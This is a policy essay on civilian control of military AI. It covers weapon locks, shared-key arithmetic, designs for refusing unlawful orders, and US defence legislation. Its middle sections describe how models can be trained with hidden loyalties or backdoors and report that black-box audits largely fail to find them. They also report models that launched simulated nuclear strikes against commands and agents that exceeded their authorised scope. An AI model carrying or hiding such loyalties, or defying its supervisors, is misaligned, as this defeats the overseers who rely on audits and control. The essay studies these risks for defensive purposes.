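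The policy in the table is the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It sets out for developers how a weapon must behave, but does not require anyone outside the chain of command to hold a key. Just Security notes that only policy keeps weapons like the Altius drone semi-autonomous. A commander who ignored that policy could therefore let such a weapon choose its own targets.

### Why fighting forces resist locks

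Nuclear planners treat a lock that blocks a lawful order as a kind of weapon failure. The American military includes the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in its reliability calculations, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). The military has spent decades building special communications to keep that probability high. A drone unit at the front has no comparable communications, and it may need to fire hundreds of times a week while the enemy jams its radios.

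The time limit on a unit's permission to fire can be hard to choose. Suppose a unit tries to renew its permission once an hour, and jamming has an 80 percent chance of blocking each attempt. If permission lasts six hours, all six attempts will fail about 26 percent of the time (0.8^6), leaving the unit unable to shoot. If it lasts 24 hours, this happens less than half a percent of the time. Real jamming tends to persist, so both figures are probably too low. But with the 24-hour limit, a unit that mutinied just after a renewal would have working weapons for a full day, much longer than the few hours for which South Korea's parliament was in danger.

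A US commission on military AI, the NSCAI, observed that an autonomous weapon may need more frequent human authorisation if it stays for a long time in a rapidly changing place, such as a city. This favours short permissions in such places, but buildings and jamming there may make the communication links needed to renew them especially poor.

An enemy could also exploit these locks by jamming more, as it could with drones that fly home when they lose contact. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, considers this objection in a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute. He suggests that a weapon that loses its link or cannot determine its position should immediately lose permission to attack, but could keep permission to navigate, watch a target or return to base. It should not regain permission to attack at the first clear signal, because an enemy could then switch its jamming on and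 off to influence when the weapon may fire.

Oktenli's answer works well for a loitering drone, which can come back later, but it would do little for troops under attack whose only remaining defence has just switched to a watching mode. He accepts that a short-range defensive weapon needs different rules from a drone flying near civilians, and wants developers to state those rules in advance and test them against jamming.

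Political pressure also works against locks. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to revise the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A commander who has often lost a radio link but never seen a mutiny will probably regard a lock that needs a signature from the capital as one of those barriers.

### Five people and three signatures

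A country can reduce the risk of a blocked order by having more key-holders than it needs. Suppose five people each hold a key. Each has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to sign an unlawful order, and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when a lawful one is urgent. All these chances are independent. If any three signatures are enough, misuse requires at least three corrupt holders:

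10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12 percent.

The factor of ten is the number of ways to choose three people from five. A lawful order fails if at least three holders are unreachable. The probability of this is 0.86 percent, using the same formula with 0.10 and 0.90 in place of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Signatures needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
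| One, from a single holder | 5% | 10% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key-holders to approve an order is safer and more reliable than having a single key-holder. Requiring all five makes misuse almost impossible, but two lawful orders in five would fail. In an emergency, such a failure could be worse for the country than the risk of a corrupt official.

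The failure rates assume that corrupt holders still sign lawful orders, but a holder who wanted an enemy or a rebellion to succeed might refuse. If every corrupt holder refused, each of the five holders would be unavailable 14.5 percent of the time, and the failure rate for the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.86 to 2.4 percent.

By checking for three separate signatures, a machine can enforce a rule that any three of five holders must agree. A lock that accepts only one code can also require three people if the code is split into shares. Take the code 7 and the curve *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*², which has the value 7 when *x* is zero. The five holders receive the curve's values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the code, but with only two points every code remains possible. Real systems use much larger numbers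 and a special kind of arithmetic. After three holders combine their shares, whoever enters the code knows it and could use it again, so somebody has to change it.

All of this protection depends on the holders being independent of one another. Suppose the president appoints three of the five holders and they always do what he asks. If he has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of misuse is also 5 percent, the same as with a single holder and about 43 times as high as with independent holders. The failure rate may not change at all, because his appointees are as easy to reach as anyone else. Exercises would therefore go smoothly, and nobody would notice from the results that the president controlled three of the keys.

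If the president appointed only two of the key-holders, he would need to find one corrupt person among the other three, and the chance of misuse would be about 0.7 percent. But a president who can dismiss a key-holder and name a replacement the same evening has effectively appointed that key-holder too. A legislature creating such a system should therefore give the rules on appointment and dismissal at least as much attention as the number of keys.

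### How shared keys fail

An enemy or a plotter may capture a key along with its holder. Three officials who work in the same building provide little protection if rebels can take the building. If they also depend on one telephone network that is down 5 percent of the time, lawful orders will fail at least 5 percent of the time, however many spare holders there are.

Insiders can bypass the key-holders if one administrator can edit the list of people whose signatures the machines accept. Changing that list should therefore require at least as many signatures as an order to attack.

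Emergency exceptions are probably the most common weakness, because every sensible system has one. A government might let the defence minister act alone if an attack has cut off the other key-holders. A corrupt minister could falsely claim that this had happened, so the chance of misuse would be at least the 5 percent assumed for him alone. People may also start using an exception whenever the normal procedure is inconvenient, as Blair says missile crews did with the two-person rule. A government could have the machines notify every key-holder when someone uses the exception, and cancel the permission after an hour unless two others confirm it. This would expose habitual abuse, but an hour might be long enough to seize a parliament.

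A leader can also dismantle the system openly. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to seizing power. But removing a lock from thousands of machines takes time and engineers, so the other key-holders might get a warning that they would not get if a president simply issued an order.

### Who should hold the keys

The defence ministry is the obvious place for a key because it has staff on duty all night and knows what the forces are doing. Its officials could stop a rogue general or a supplier's engineer, but they are much less likely to stop the president who appointed them. In South Korea, the defence minister helped to plan the president's self-coup.

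Because a legislature is often the target of a self-coup, it has the strongest reason to resist one. But its key-holders may be in hiding or under arrest when the order arrives, so their keys would have to work from anywhere. Opposition members might also leak a lawful operation or refuse to authorise it for party advantage. Lewis and Tertrais doubt that Congress should share in nuclear launch decisions, partly because the president is commander-in-chief and partly because Congress has long avoided decisions about war that it already has the power to make. They would only require the president, when time allows, to hear advice from the vice president, the defence secretary and the country's most senior officer. That could slow an impulsive president, but a determined president could ignore the advice.

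Judges are harder for a president to dismiss, and they are used to asking whether an action is lawful. But they usually hear both sides and take weeks to decide. A judge who had quickly signed an order after hearing only the army's version of the facts could hardly try the resulting case fairly. Forethought suggests a possible judicial veto over orders to military AI. Under a veto, an order goes ahead unless a judge objects, so a plotter can defeat the safeguard by cutting off the judge's phone. If the judge instead holds a key, the order needs the judge's signature, and cutting off the phone blocks it.

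A separate service with its own budget and commanders could specialise in holding keys. It could answer at any hour and would understand the weapons, but it might also become a second armed power, able to disable the army in a dispute or sell its cooperation to a politician. South Korea's Presidential Security Service was separate from the army, and Yoon used it to keep investigators away.

Every candidate has a serious weakness, so dividing the keys among several institutions is better than giving them all to the most trustworthy one. The keys might go to the defence minister, a senior officer, a judge, and one legislator each from the government and the opposition. The president could appoint at most two of these keyholders. But this group would be far too slow to authorise daily fighting at the front.

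A shared-authorisation rule could cover only orders for autonomous weapons to attack people or buildings inside the country. Lawful governments seldom need to give such orders, so delaying them would do little harm, while a self-coup would depend on such orders. The rule could exempt air defences, provided their interceptors could not also attack targets on the ground.

An armed rebellion in the capital would be the hardest test of shared authorisation. The government might need its drones there within the hour, after rebels had already captured two of the five key-holders. The other three would all have to sign, and if each is reachable 90 percent of the time, the order would fail 27 percent of the time. Deputies in other cities would improve those odds, but each deputy would be one more person a plotter could bribe.

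## How an AI system should treat unlawful orders

Locks and shared keys can stop an unlawful order before it reaches a weapon. If the key-holders sign the order, or the weapon has no lock, only the person or machine carrying it out can still refuse. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse in the worst cases, but an autonomous weapon has no such duty, so its designers have to decide how it will respond.

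### What the soldier's duty covers

American soldiers have to obey only lawful orders and must disobey "manifestly" unlawful ones, as Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) explains. An order is manifestly unlawful if any reasonable person would see that it is a crime, such as an order to shoot prisoners. But when soldiers judge an order, they may consider only some of the legal limits on their government, notably those that protect human dignity. The duty is therefore a better safeguard against massacres than against self-coups. An order to stand in a line outside a parliament doesn't obviously threaten anyone's dignity, and the soldiers may not know whether the decree behind it is valid.

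The duty also depends on punishment. A soldier who shoots prisoners may go to prison even if his commander told him to do it, but nobody can court-martial a drone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fear of personal liability is one of the most powerful checks on government officials, and that AI systems would lack it. The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a prison and tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden, but the law he would have used applies only to persons, and the state may be immune.

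The people who still handle the machines keep their own duties. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro considers whether military personnel must disobey unlawful orders that involve an autonomous system. Even if they must, a technician who knows nothing about a drone's targets cannot recognise that attacking them is a crime, so only the drone's design can prevent it.

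Amnesty International has objected to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that they should be able to refuse one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls this a catch-22, because governments promise that humans will control military AI, and a machine that can refuse seems to break that promise. The conflict is smaller if the machine can refuse only by doing nothing. A drone that stays on the ground can spoil an operation but cannot start one. A drone that kept flying after its operator told it to land would be far more dangerous, whatever the reason, so no design should let a machine refuse an order to stop.

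### One order and four designs

Suppose a prime minister has lost his majority, and parliament will vote him out in the morning. At midnight he signs an emergency decree and orders 200 armed drones to surround the parliament building and let nobody in. The constitution allows emergency decrees during an armed attack, but it also requires that parliament be free to meet and revoke them. The prime minister says his intelligence service has warned him about terrorists.

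In the simplest design, an AI system obeys any authenticated user. Suppose a prime minister orders drones to surround a building under a decree that may be invalid. The drones verify the prime minister's signature and carry out the order without checking whether the decree is valid.

Drones could instead accept an order only if it had passed through each office in the chain of command, from the prime minister to the defence minister, the chief of defence and the drone commander. The prime minister would then need three other people to cooperate. But, as with shared keys, he could replace a reluctant chief of defence the same night. In some countries the design might not provide even this check. American orders usually run through the defence secretary, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that the constitution lets the president command the forces directly.

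A more ambitious design obeys the law as the system understands it. In this version, a language model at headquarters reads every order before it goes out. It compares the decree with the constitution and past rulings, and estimates a 60 percent chance that a court would strike it down. The model then needs a rule for acting under doubt. Let *p* be the chance that an order is unlawful, *U* the harm of carrying out an unlawful order, and *R* the harm of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or in other words when

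*p* > *R* / (*U* + *R*).

If helping a self-coup would be nine times as bad as leaving parliament unguarded, the model should refuse whenever *p* is above 10 percent, so it refuses here. For an order to shoot down a missile heading for a city, wrongly refusing might be nine times as bad as wrongly obeying, and the model should refuse only above 90 percent. No statute contains these ratios, so somebody has to choose them. If a prime minister could choose them, he or she might set the threshold at 90 percent for every order.

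Finally, designers could give the drones a short, fixed list of acts to refuse, whoever orders them and whatever the justification. The list might include keeping legislators out of their building, detaining judges and firing on unarmed crowds. The drones would then refuse the prime minister's order without checking whether the decree was valid. Engineers can test a short list thoroughly, and a government can publish it so that officers know in advance that the drones would not help the prime minister. But a plotter might find gaps in the list, such as having the drones block the bridges that legislators must cross or keep legislators at home "for their protection".

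The same designs would respond differently to two other orders.

| Design | A colonel with the prime minister's stolen credentials orders the blockade | The government orders drones to protect parliament from armed rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated user | Obey | Obey |
| Chain of command | Refuse, unless the other offices pass the order on | Obey, once every office has passed the order on |
| Law as the system understands it | Refuse, if it doubts the decree or notices the theft | Obey, if it believes the report about rebels |
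| Fixed list | Refuse | Obey, as long as members can still get in |

A country can combine designs. A system that accepted orders only through the chain of command, and checked them against a fixed list, would stop the thief and the prime minister without having to interpret a decree. Grimal and Pollard consider, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, whether future robots should also refuse orders that break the rules of engagement, or even orders that appear immoral. Each addition might prevent some wrongs but would leave more to the judgement of the system and the people who trained it.

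### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues make the most developed case for the broader, law-based design. They want AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, to serve their superiors loyally but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so would help their superior and they expect to get away with it. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a military team of AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Henchmen would try to carry out the order, while law-following agents would refuse.

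O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents read the laws as legislators wrote them, look up court decisions and consult lawyers in hard cases, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. The agents would have to respect the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, but would not have to obey every law. Before a government could use an agent in a sensitive role, the agent would have to pass a test of how reliably it follows the law. Lawsuits after the event would be a weak substitute, because legal immunities often protect governments and their officials.

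The proposal concerns agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which did not exist when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Many details remain open, and more than forty scholars discussed them at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

Military tests suggest that how often a model refuses requests is a poor guide to how well its answers comply with the law. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored language models on how well their answers to military scenarios complied with legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent and refused 8 percent of requests, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 percent and refused 18 percent. Three models small enough to run on a local device scored between 31 and 38.5 percent and refused at most 1.5 percent. A drone that has lost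 its link to headquarters would have to rely on a model small enough to run on board, so for now the law-based design is more plausible for planning software in a data centre than for the weapons themselves.

### Doubtful law and hidden facts

Lawyers would argue for weeks about whether the midnight decree was lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a system relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They consider having it predict how a court would rule, leaving out illegitimate influences such as the chance of bribing the judge. But courts never consider many of the rules that bind a government. An American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If military AI had to accept those interpretations, a president could make it treat his own order as lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open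 whether a machine that rejected such interpretations would intrude on the president's authority.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This would work well against a prime minister who needed the drones, but not if he already had 300 loyal soldiers and parliament's defenders were relying on the drones, because neutrality would then disarm the defenders.

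Legal concepts designed for people can also give the wrong result when applied to an AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of intent. In South Korea's insurrection case, guilt depended on sharing the plot's aim. An AI system that checked only its own conduct might conclude that it had no such aim and could follow the order. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a human who did the same thing would be breaking the law. But a private at the cordon who knew nothing of the plan might not be guilty of insurrection either. To recognize a self-coup, the system has to consider what the person giving the order is trying to do.

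The person giving an unlawful order controls much of what the system knows. A prime minister, for example, can invent a terrorist threat, and his intelligence service can supply reports to match. He can also divide the operation into parts that look harmless, such as three patrols on three streets that together close off the parliament. Or he can call the whole operation an exercise. A system that relaxes its rules during exercises will then help him, but one that never relaxes them will be hard to train with.

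Designers can make refusals depend on facts that a plotter would find hard to fake. A drone can check its position against a map of the parliament grounds, whatever the reason it was sent there. A rule might let drones enter those grounds only if the speaker of parliament had also signed the order. The rule would not reveal the prime minister's purpose, but he would need the signature of someone with good reason to ask about it. It would not prevent plots carried out elsewhere, such as the South Korean drone flights over Pyongyang.

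### Provoked refusals and the power of trainers

An enemy could exploit an AI system's refusals. If drones refuse to fire near ambulances, the enemy can paint red crosses on its missile launchers. If they refuse to take part in coups, it can spread forged evidence of one on the first night of an invasion. An attacker with access to the training process might also plant a flaw that makes weapons avoid targets carrying a particular visual marker, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity*.

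Some of this risk already exists with human soldiers, who also hesitate to fire on ambulances, but a trick that fools one drone may fool every drone with the same software. Applying the coup rules only inside the country would remove most of the danger abroad. At home, several key-holders could be given joint power to override a refusal that an enemy had provoked. A single commander with that power could also override a refusal to help him seize parliament.

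A harder objection is that whoever trains an AI system to refuse orders gains power over the armed forces without being elected. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that law is a more legitimate guide than a developer's own values, because elected representatives make it and courts can settle disputes about it. They cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse after its developers had adjusted it to produce more diverse pictures.

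This answers only part of the objection, because the developer still decides how to turn thousands of pages of law into training. Courts could also gain too much power. If every law-following system updated itself after each ruling, a single judge could change how a whole government behaves overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

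A short list of forbidden acts leaves the trainers less discretion. A legislature could debate ten such acts, vote on them and pay outsiders to check that the drones refuse those acts and nothing else. It could not do the same for a model's understanding of constitutional law. For weapons, this seems a good reason to prefer the list, even though it would miss many crimes that a perfect legal reasoner would catch.

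### Loyalty by instruction and by training

An AI system can also be loyal to one office-holder instead of to the law. The open way to arrange this is through the written instructions that operators usually give a language model before any user's request. A president's staff could add a sentence telling the model to treat his orders as final. Anyone with access to the instructions can read that sentence, and an administrator can delete it within a minute. The staff might classify the instructions as secret, but an inspector with the right clearance would still know where to look.

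A developer or a rogue employee can make a model loyal to one person by training it on examples in which it favours that person under certain conditions, mixed with many more in which it behaves normally. The loyalty is then stored in the model's weights, so no inspector can read it and deleting the model's instructions would not remove it.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish simple backdoors, which a trigger phrase activates, from sophisticated loyalties, in which a model works out how to advance someone's interests in many situations. They think simple backdoors are already feasible. They think current models lack the intelligence, situational awareness and ability to act independently that sophisticated loyalties require, but may acquire them soon.

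### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

Researchers test auditing methods on models they have deliberately trained to have hidden objectives. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, some teams trained such models while others, given different amounts of access, tried to discover the objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover hidden objectives, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

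Lamerton and Roger then built models with a loyalty to a particular politician. They trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, if a user's extreme views would benefit that politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. In new conversations that met the conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, they did so at most 1 percent of the time.

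The auditors had black-box access, meaning they could exchange text with the models but not examine their weights or training data. They used five methods, including asking direct questions and writing the start of an incriminating answer for the model to complete. Each method produced 30 responses from each model. The table shows how often the three main models' responses revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditors knew | Share of responses that revealed the loyalty |
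|---|---|
| The model may have a hidden objective | 0% |
| It may have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| The conditions that activate the loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 0 to 17%, depending on the method and model |

Petri, an automated auditing program, did no better without the politician's name. Its results were hard to interpret even when the auditors knew both the name and the conditions. It drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three models, but also in 70 percent of its conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training.

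Even if direct questions expose the loyalty in only 10 percent of responses, an auditor who knows the name and collects 30 responses will probably see it more than once. But the researchers knew what they had built when they judged the responses, whereas a real auditor would have to decide whether a few odd answers meant anything. The loyalty was also harder to find when the researchers mixed the planted examples with more ordinary data. In those versions, direct questions exposed it in at most one response out of 30.

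Access to the training data made a large difference. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data by how worrying they were. The ratings helped identify the planted examples even when these made up only about 3 percent of the data, though with more false alarms. At that concentration, a random sample of 100 has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one planted example (1 − 0.96875^100).

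Simple backdoors are harder to catch this way because they need few examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If an attacker hid 250 documents among 100 million, a random sample of 100 would have a one in 4,000 chance of including any. Software could scan all of them, but if it flagged one harmless document in a thousand, the 250 would be among about 100,000 false alarms.

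These experiments do not show how often real audits would fail. The models were small by current standards, and each method used only ten written prompts. A determined team of auditors with access to the model weights might do much better. But a state or company planting a real loyalty could spend more on hiding it than two researchers did.

### Accepting a system from a company or the state

A defence ministry that can only exchange text with a supplier's model should not treat a clean audit as evidence that the model has no hidden loyalty. It needs the training data, the weights, and records of who changed either. A supplier may withhold these to protect its trade secrets. The ministry could then let the model summarise reports that people will check, but keep it away from weapons.

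Auditors should also test for loyalty to particular people, since black-box methods worked only when the auditors knew the beneficiary's name. In most countries the list of plausible beneficiaries would fit on one page and include the head of government, the defence minister, senior commanders, the supplier's owner and a few foreign leaders. Testing every name would take little effort, but it would miss loyalty to an obscure engineer, which is one reason to ask for the data as well.

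A state laboratory can give its own ministry all of this access, which removes the problem of trade secrets. But the auditors may work for the person the model is trained to be loyal to. If a president ordered the laboratory to train a model to be loyal to him, its director could approve the audit and classify the evidence. The auditors should therefore include people the president cannot dismiss, with the same access to weights and data that the ministry would demand from a company.

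Nobody can certify an AI model's loyalty as confidently as inspectors once identified missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a nuclear treaty that banned one of two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

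Banerjee and Aarne therefore include among their defences AI control, which assumes that a model may be compromised and tries to detect and block harmful actions while it is running. On a drone, engineers could do part of this quite simply by putting the list of forbidden acts in a separate, conventional program that checks every command from the AI model before the motors or weapons respond. The program might contain a map of the parliament grounds and a rule against entering them without the speaker's signature. A hidden loyalty in the model could not change that rule, and an inspector could read the program line by line. However, such a simple program can block only what it can recognise, and it cannot reliably tell a peaceful crowd from an armed one.

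### When a system follows nobody's intention

A system might also disobey an order without being loyal to anyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods cannot guarantee that an AI system will do what its developers intend, so a system meant to be law-abiding might still break the law. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which models in simulations launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Models may behave differently in a role-play, but the problem also occurs outside simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond the scope the companies had authorised.

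To a minister, drones refusing orders would look like a mutiny, but the usual remedies for mutiny would not help. The drones would have no ringleader to arrest, no demands to negotiate over and no careers to lose by disobeying.

Letting machines refuse could also make such a failure harder to recognise. Suppose 40 of 200 drones stay on the ground when a government orders them to meet an invasion. The minister has to find out quickly whether they are broken, have detected a forbidden act or are under somebody else's control. The separate program could help by reporting which rule it applied each time it blocked a command. If a drone stayed down without such a report, technicians would know to look for a fault or sabotage.

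## What legislatures, courts and auditors can see and forbid

A minister whose drones won't take off can order technicians to inspect them. Legislators, judges and outside auditors usually have to ask someone else what military software does, and they may have to ask the people they suspect. Their oversight matters most when the ministers and officers with direct access are involved in misusing the software.

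These civilians have six main tools, and each one depends on information that someone else can hold back.

| Tool | What it needs to know about software | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and funding | Which programmes contain AI, and what each part costs | The defence ministry, by how it writes its budget |
| Statutory bans | Whether a system does the forbidden thing | The armed service that runs it |
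| Required reports | Changes, waivers and failures | The officials who write the reports |
| Inspection | The code, the weights and a working copy | The contractor or the armed service |
| Investigation | Logs, messages and witnesses | Contractors and the leader's office |
| Judicial review | Evidence that the software harmed a particular person | The government, by claiming secrecy |

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

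American lawmakers use several of these tools in the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending, though a separate act provides the money. Presidents rarely want to veto the whole bill, so Congress can use it to impose conditions they would otherwise reject. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites earlier acts that effectively barred the government from using Huawei's equipment and DeepSeek's AI.

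Congress can also hold back money until officials do something. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June, would stop the Pentagon from spending anything to cut troop numbers in Europe until 90 days after the American commander there and the defence secretary had each sent Congress a certification. Congress could do the same for software, releasing money for a drone fleet only after two officials had separately certified who could command it. But while anyone can see whether troops have left Germany, an update that lets drones attack without asking an operator costs almost nothing and leaves no visible sign, so a committee would learn of it only if someone told it.

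The committee voted 18 to 9 for its version, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Its rules on AI and autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main clauses:

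- Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's own directive. Systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it, take manual control through a fail-safe, and see adequate monitoring data.
- The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic that systems use to select targets.
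- Systems would have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.
- The senior review of new autonomous weapons would become law, with criteria for testing them.
- The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
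- Nobody could use AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

In the bill, the committee is trying to regulate autonomous weapons while having the Pentagon buy more of them. It also wants a new command for robotic and autonomous systems and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Putting the senior review into law would probably strengthen civilian control more than the phrases about judgement and responsibility. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive whenever the president asks, as Trump did in June, but only Congress can change a statute. The records of target selection could also be valuable if somebody outside the chain of command reads them. "Ultimate human responsibility" is less useful against a mutiny or a self-coup, because an officer who orders troops to attack the government is still a responsible human commander.

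The nuclear ban is clearer by comparison, because it forbids an act instead of requiring an appropriate amount of something. AI could still influence a launch under the ban. If a president ordered one because software had wrongly reported incoming missiles, the president would still have made the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out. The committee's text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democrats' proposals, although surveillance was one of the two subjects of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

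Several senators had introduced their own bills that month. The committee used substantial parts of Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* concerned the design and safety of autonomous weapons.

The House version would leave more to the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. Investigators may find that requirement more useful than anything the Senate committee wrote about judgement, because it would produce names. The House bill also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for putting new models into service faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services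 Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. A subcommittee print from the House Armed Services Committee would extend a trial of near real-time monitoring to at least three more kinds of weapon.

The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Negotiators then had to merge it with the Senate's. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, people close to the talks expected on 4 December that the agreed text would come as soon as that week. They said leaders of both chambers had agreed to add limits on selling AI chips to China. The fate of the clauses on autonomous weapons was not yet public.

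### Reports that arrive late or miss the small systems

Every annual defence authorization act since fiscal 2024 has required more information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on these weapons. It must also report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 act requires written, unclassified notice within 30 days whenever the deputy secretary waives the directive's senior review. The notice must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

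Basumallik and colleagues found a gap in the last of these duties, because the Pentagon need not tell Congress when it extends a waiver. It could tell the committees in 2027 that a new drone needs a waiver for about a year, and the drone could still be in service without a review in 2031. Later annual reports might not mention it. The Senate committee's bill does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could keep granting them.

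The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but it defines "major" as having at least 500 users a year. Maven qualifies, with tens of thousands of users, but a targeting program for a single cell of 20 people would not, even if those 20 could do the work that once took 2,000. The threshold keeps the task manageable, but it leaves out the kind of system that could let a few people direct a large force.

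These assessments are not due until January 2028, about two years after the act became law. A system that developers revise every 90 days would go through eight versions in that time. The act also created a committee of senior officials to plan for much more capable AI, but gave it no staff or budget of its own. The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report reaches Congress on 31 January 2027. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public document showed by the end of June 2026 that it had met.

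A report also depends on the honesty and interest of whoever writes it. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who take that seriously have little reason to look hard for problems that would slow them down. Congress could ask for the raw records as well as the summaries, but it would then need staff who understood them. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since hired more technical specialists, but they serve the whole of Congress.

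### Repair rights and technical data

An army that cannot repair its equipment without asking the manufacturer also has trouble finding out what the equipment's software does. The House and Senate versions of the 2027 bill both contain "right to repair" provisions, which would give the armed services more access to technical data that contractors hold, such as drawings, manuals and test procedures. The House committee adopted a right-to-repair amendment by voice vote with support from both parties, a year after a similar reform failed. Field explains that the Senate version defines the government's rights more narrowly than the House version and does not settle how they would apply to subcontractors and commercial suppliers. The omission is serious for AI because the main contractor often buys the model from another company.

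The repair provisions may not survive. While negotiators were working on the final bill, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that it would include major repair reforms, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

Contractors have a reasonable objection to these reforms. A company that has spent its own money on a design may lose later sales if the government hands the drawings to a competitor, and it will charge more at the start or stay out of defence work. Congress could meet part of this objection by limiting the data to repair and inspection.

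Even a strong repair law might do little to help the armed services understand or change their AI systems. American procurement rules generally exclude computer software from the definition of technical data and cover it separately. Army mechanics with a drone's repair manual could replace its camera and reinstall the last version of its software, but they could not necessarily read or change that software. A legislature that wanted the services to understand their AI systems would have to name the code, weights and training records in the law.

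Repair rights would also go to the armed services, not to Congress. As with state-owned computers, the forces would depend less on suppliers, but the suppliers would be less likely to notice misuse. A law that gives the services this access should therefore give auditors the same access at the same time.

### Contractors between Congress and the White House

Some of the best witnesses to misuse of military software work for contractors, and the White House has tried to gain more control over what they tell Congress. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers protected by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets a president keep some internal advice confidential. A company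 that disobeys may lose its contracts and its right to bid for new ones, although agencies must consider which penalty fits (Higham 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*).

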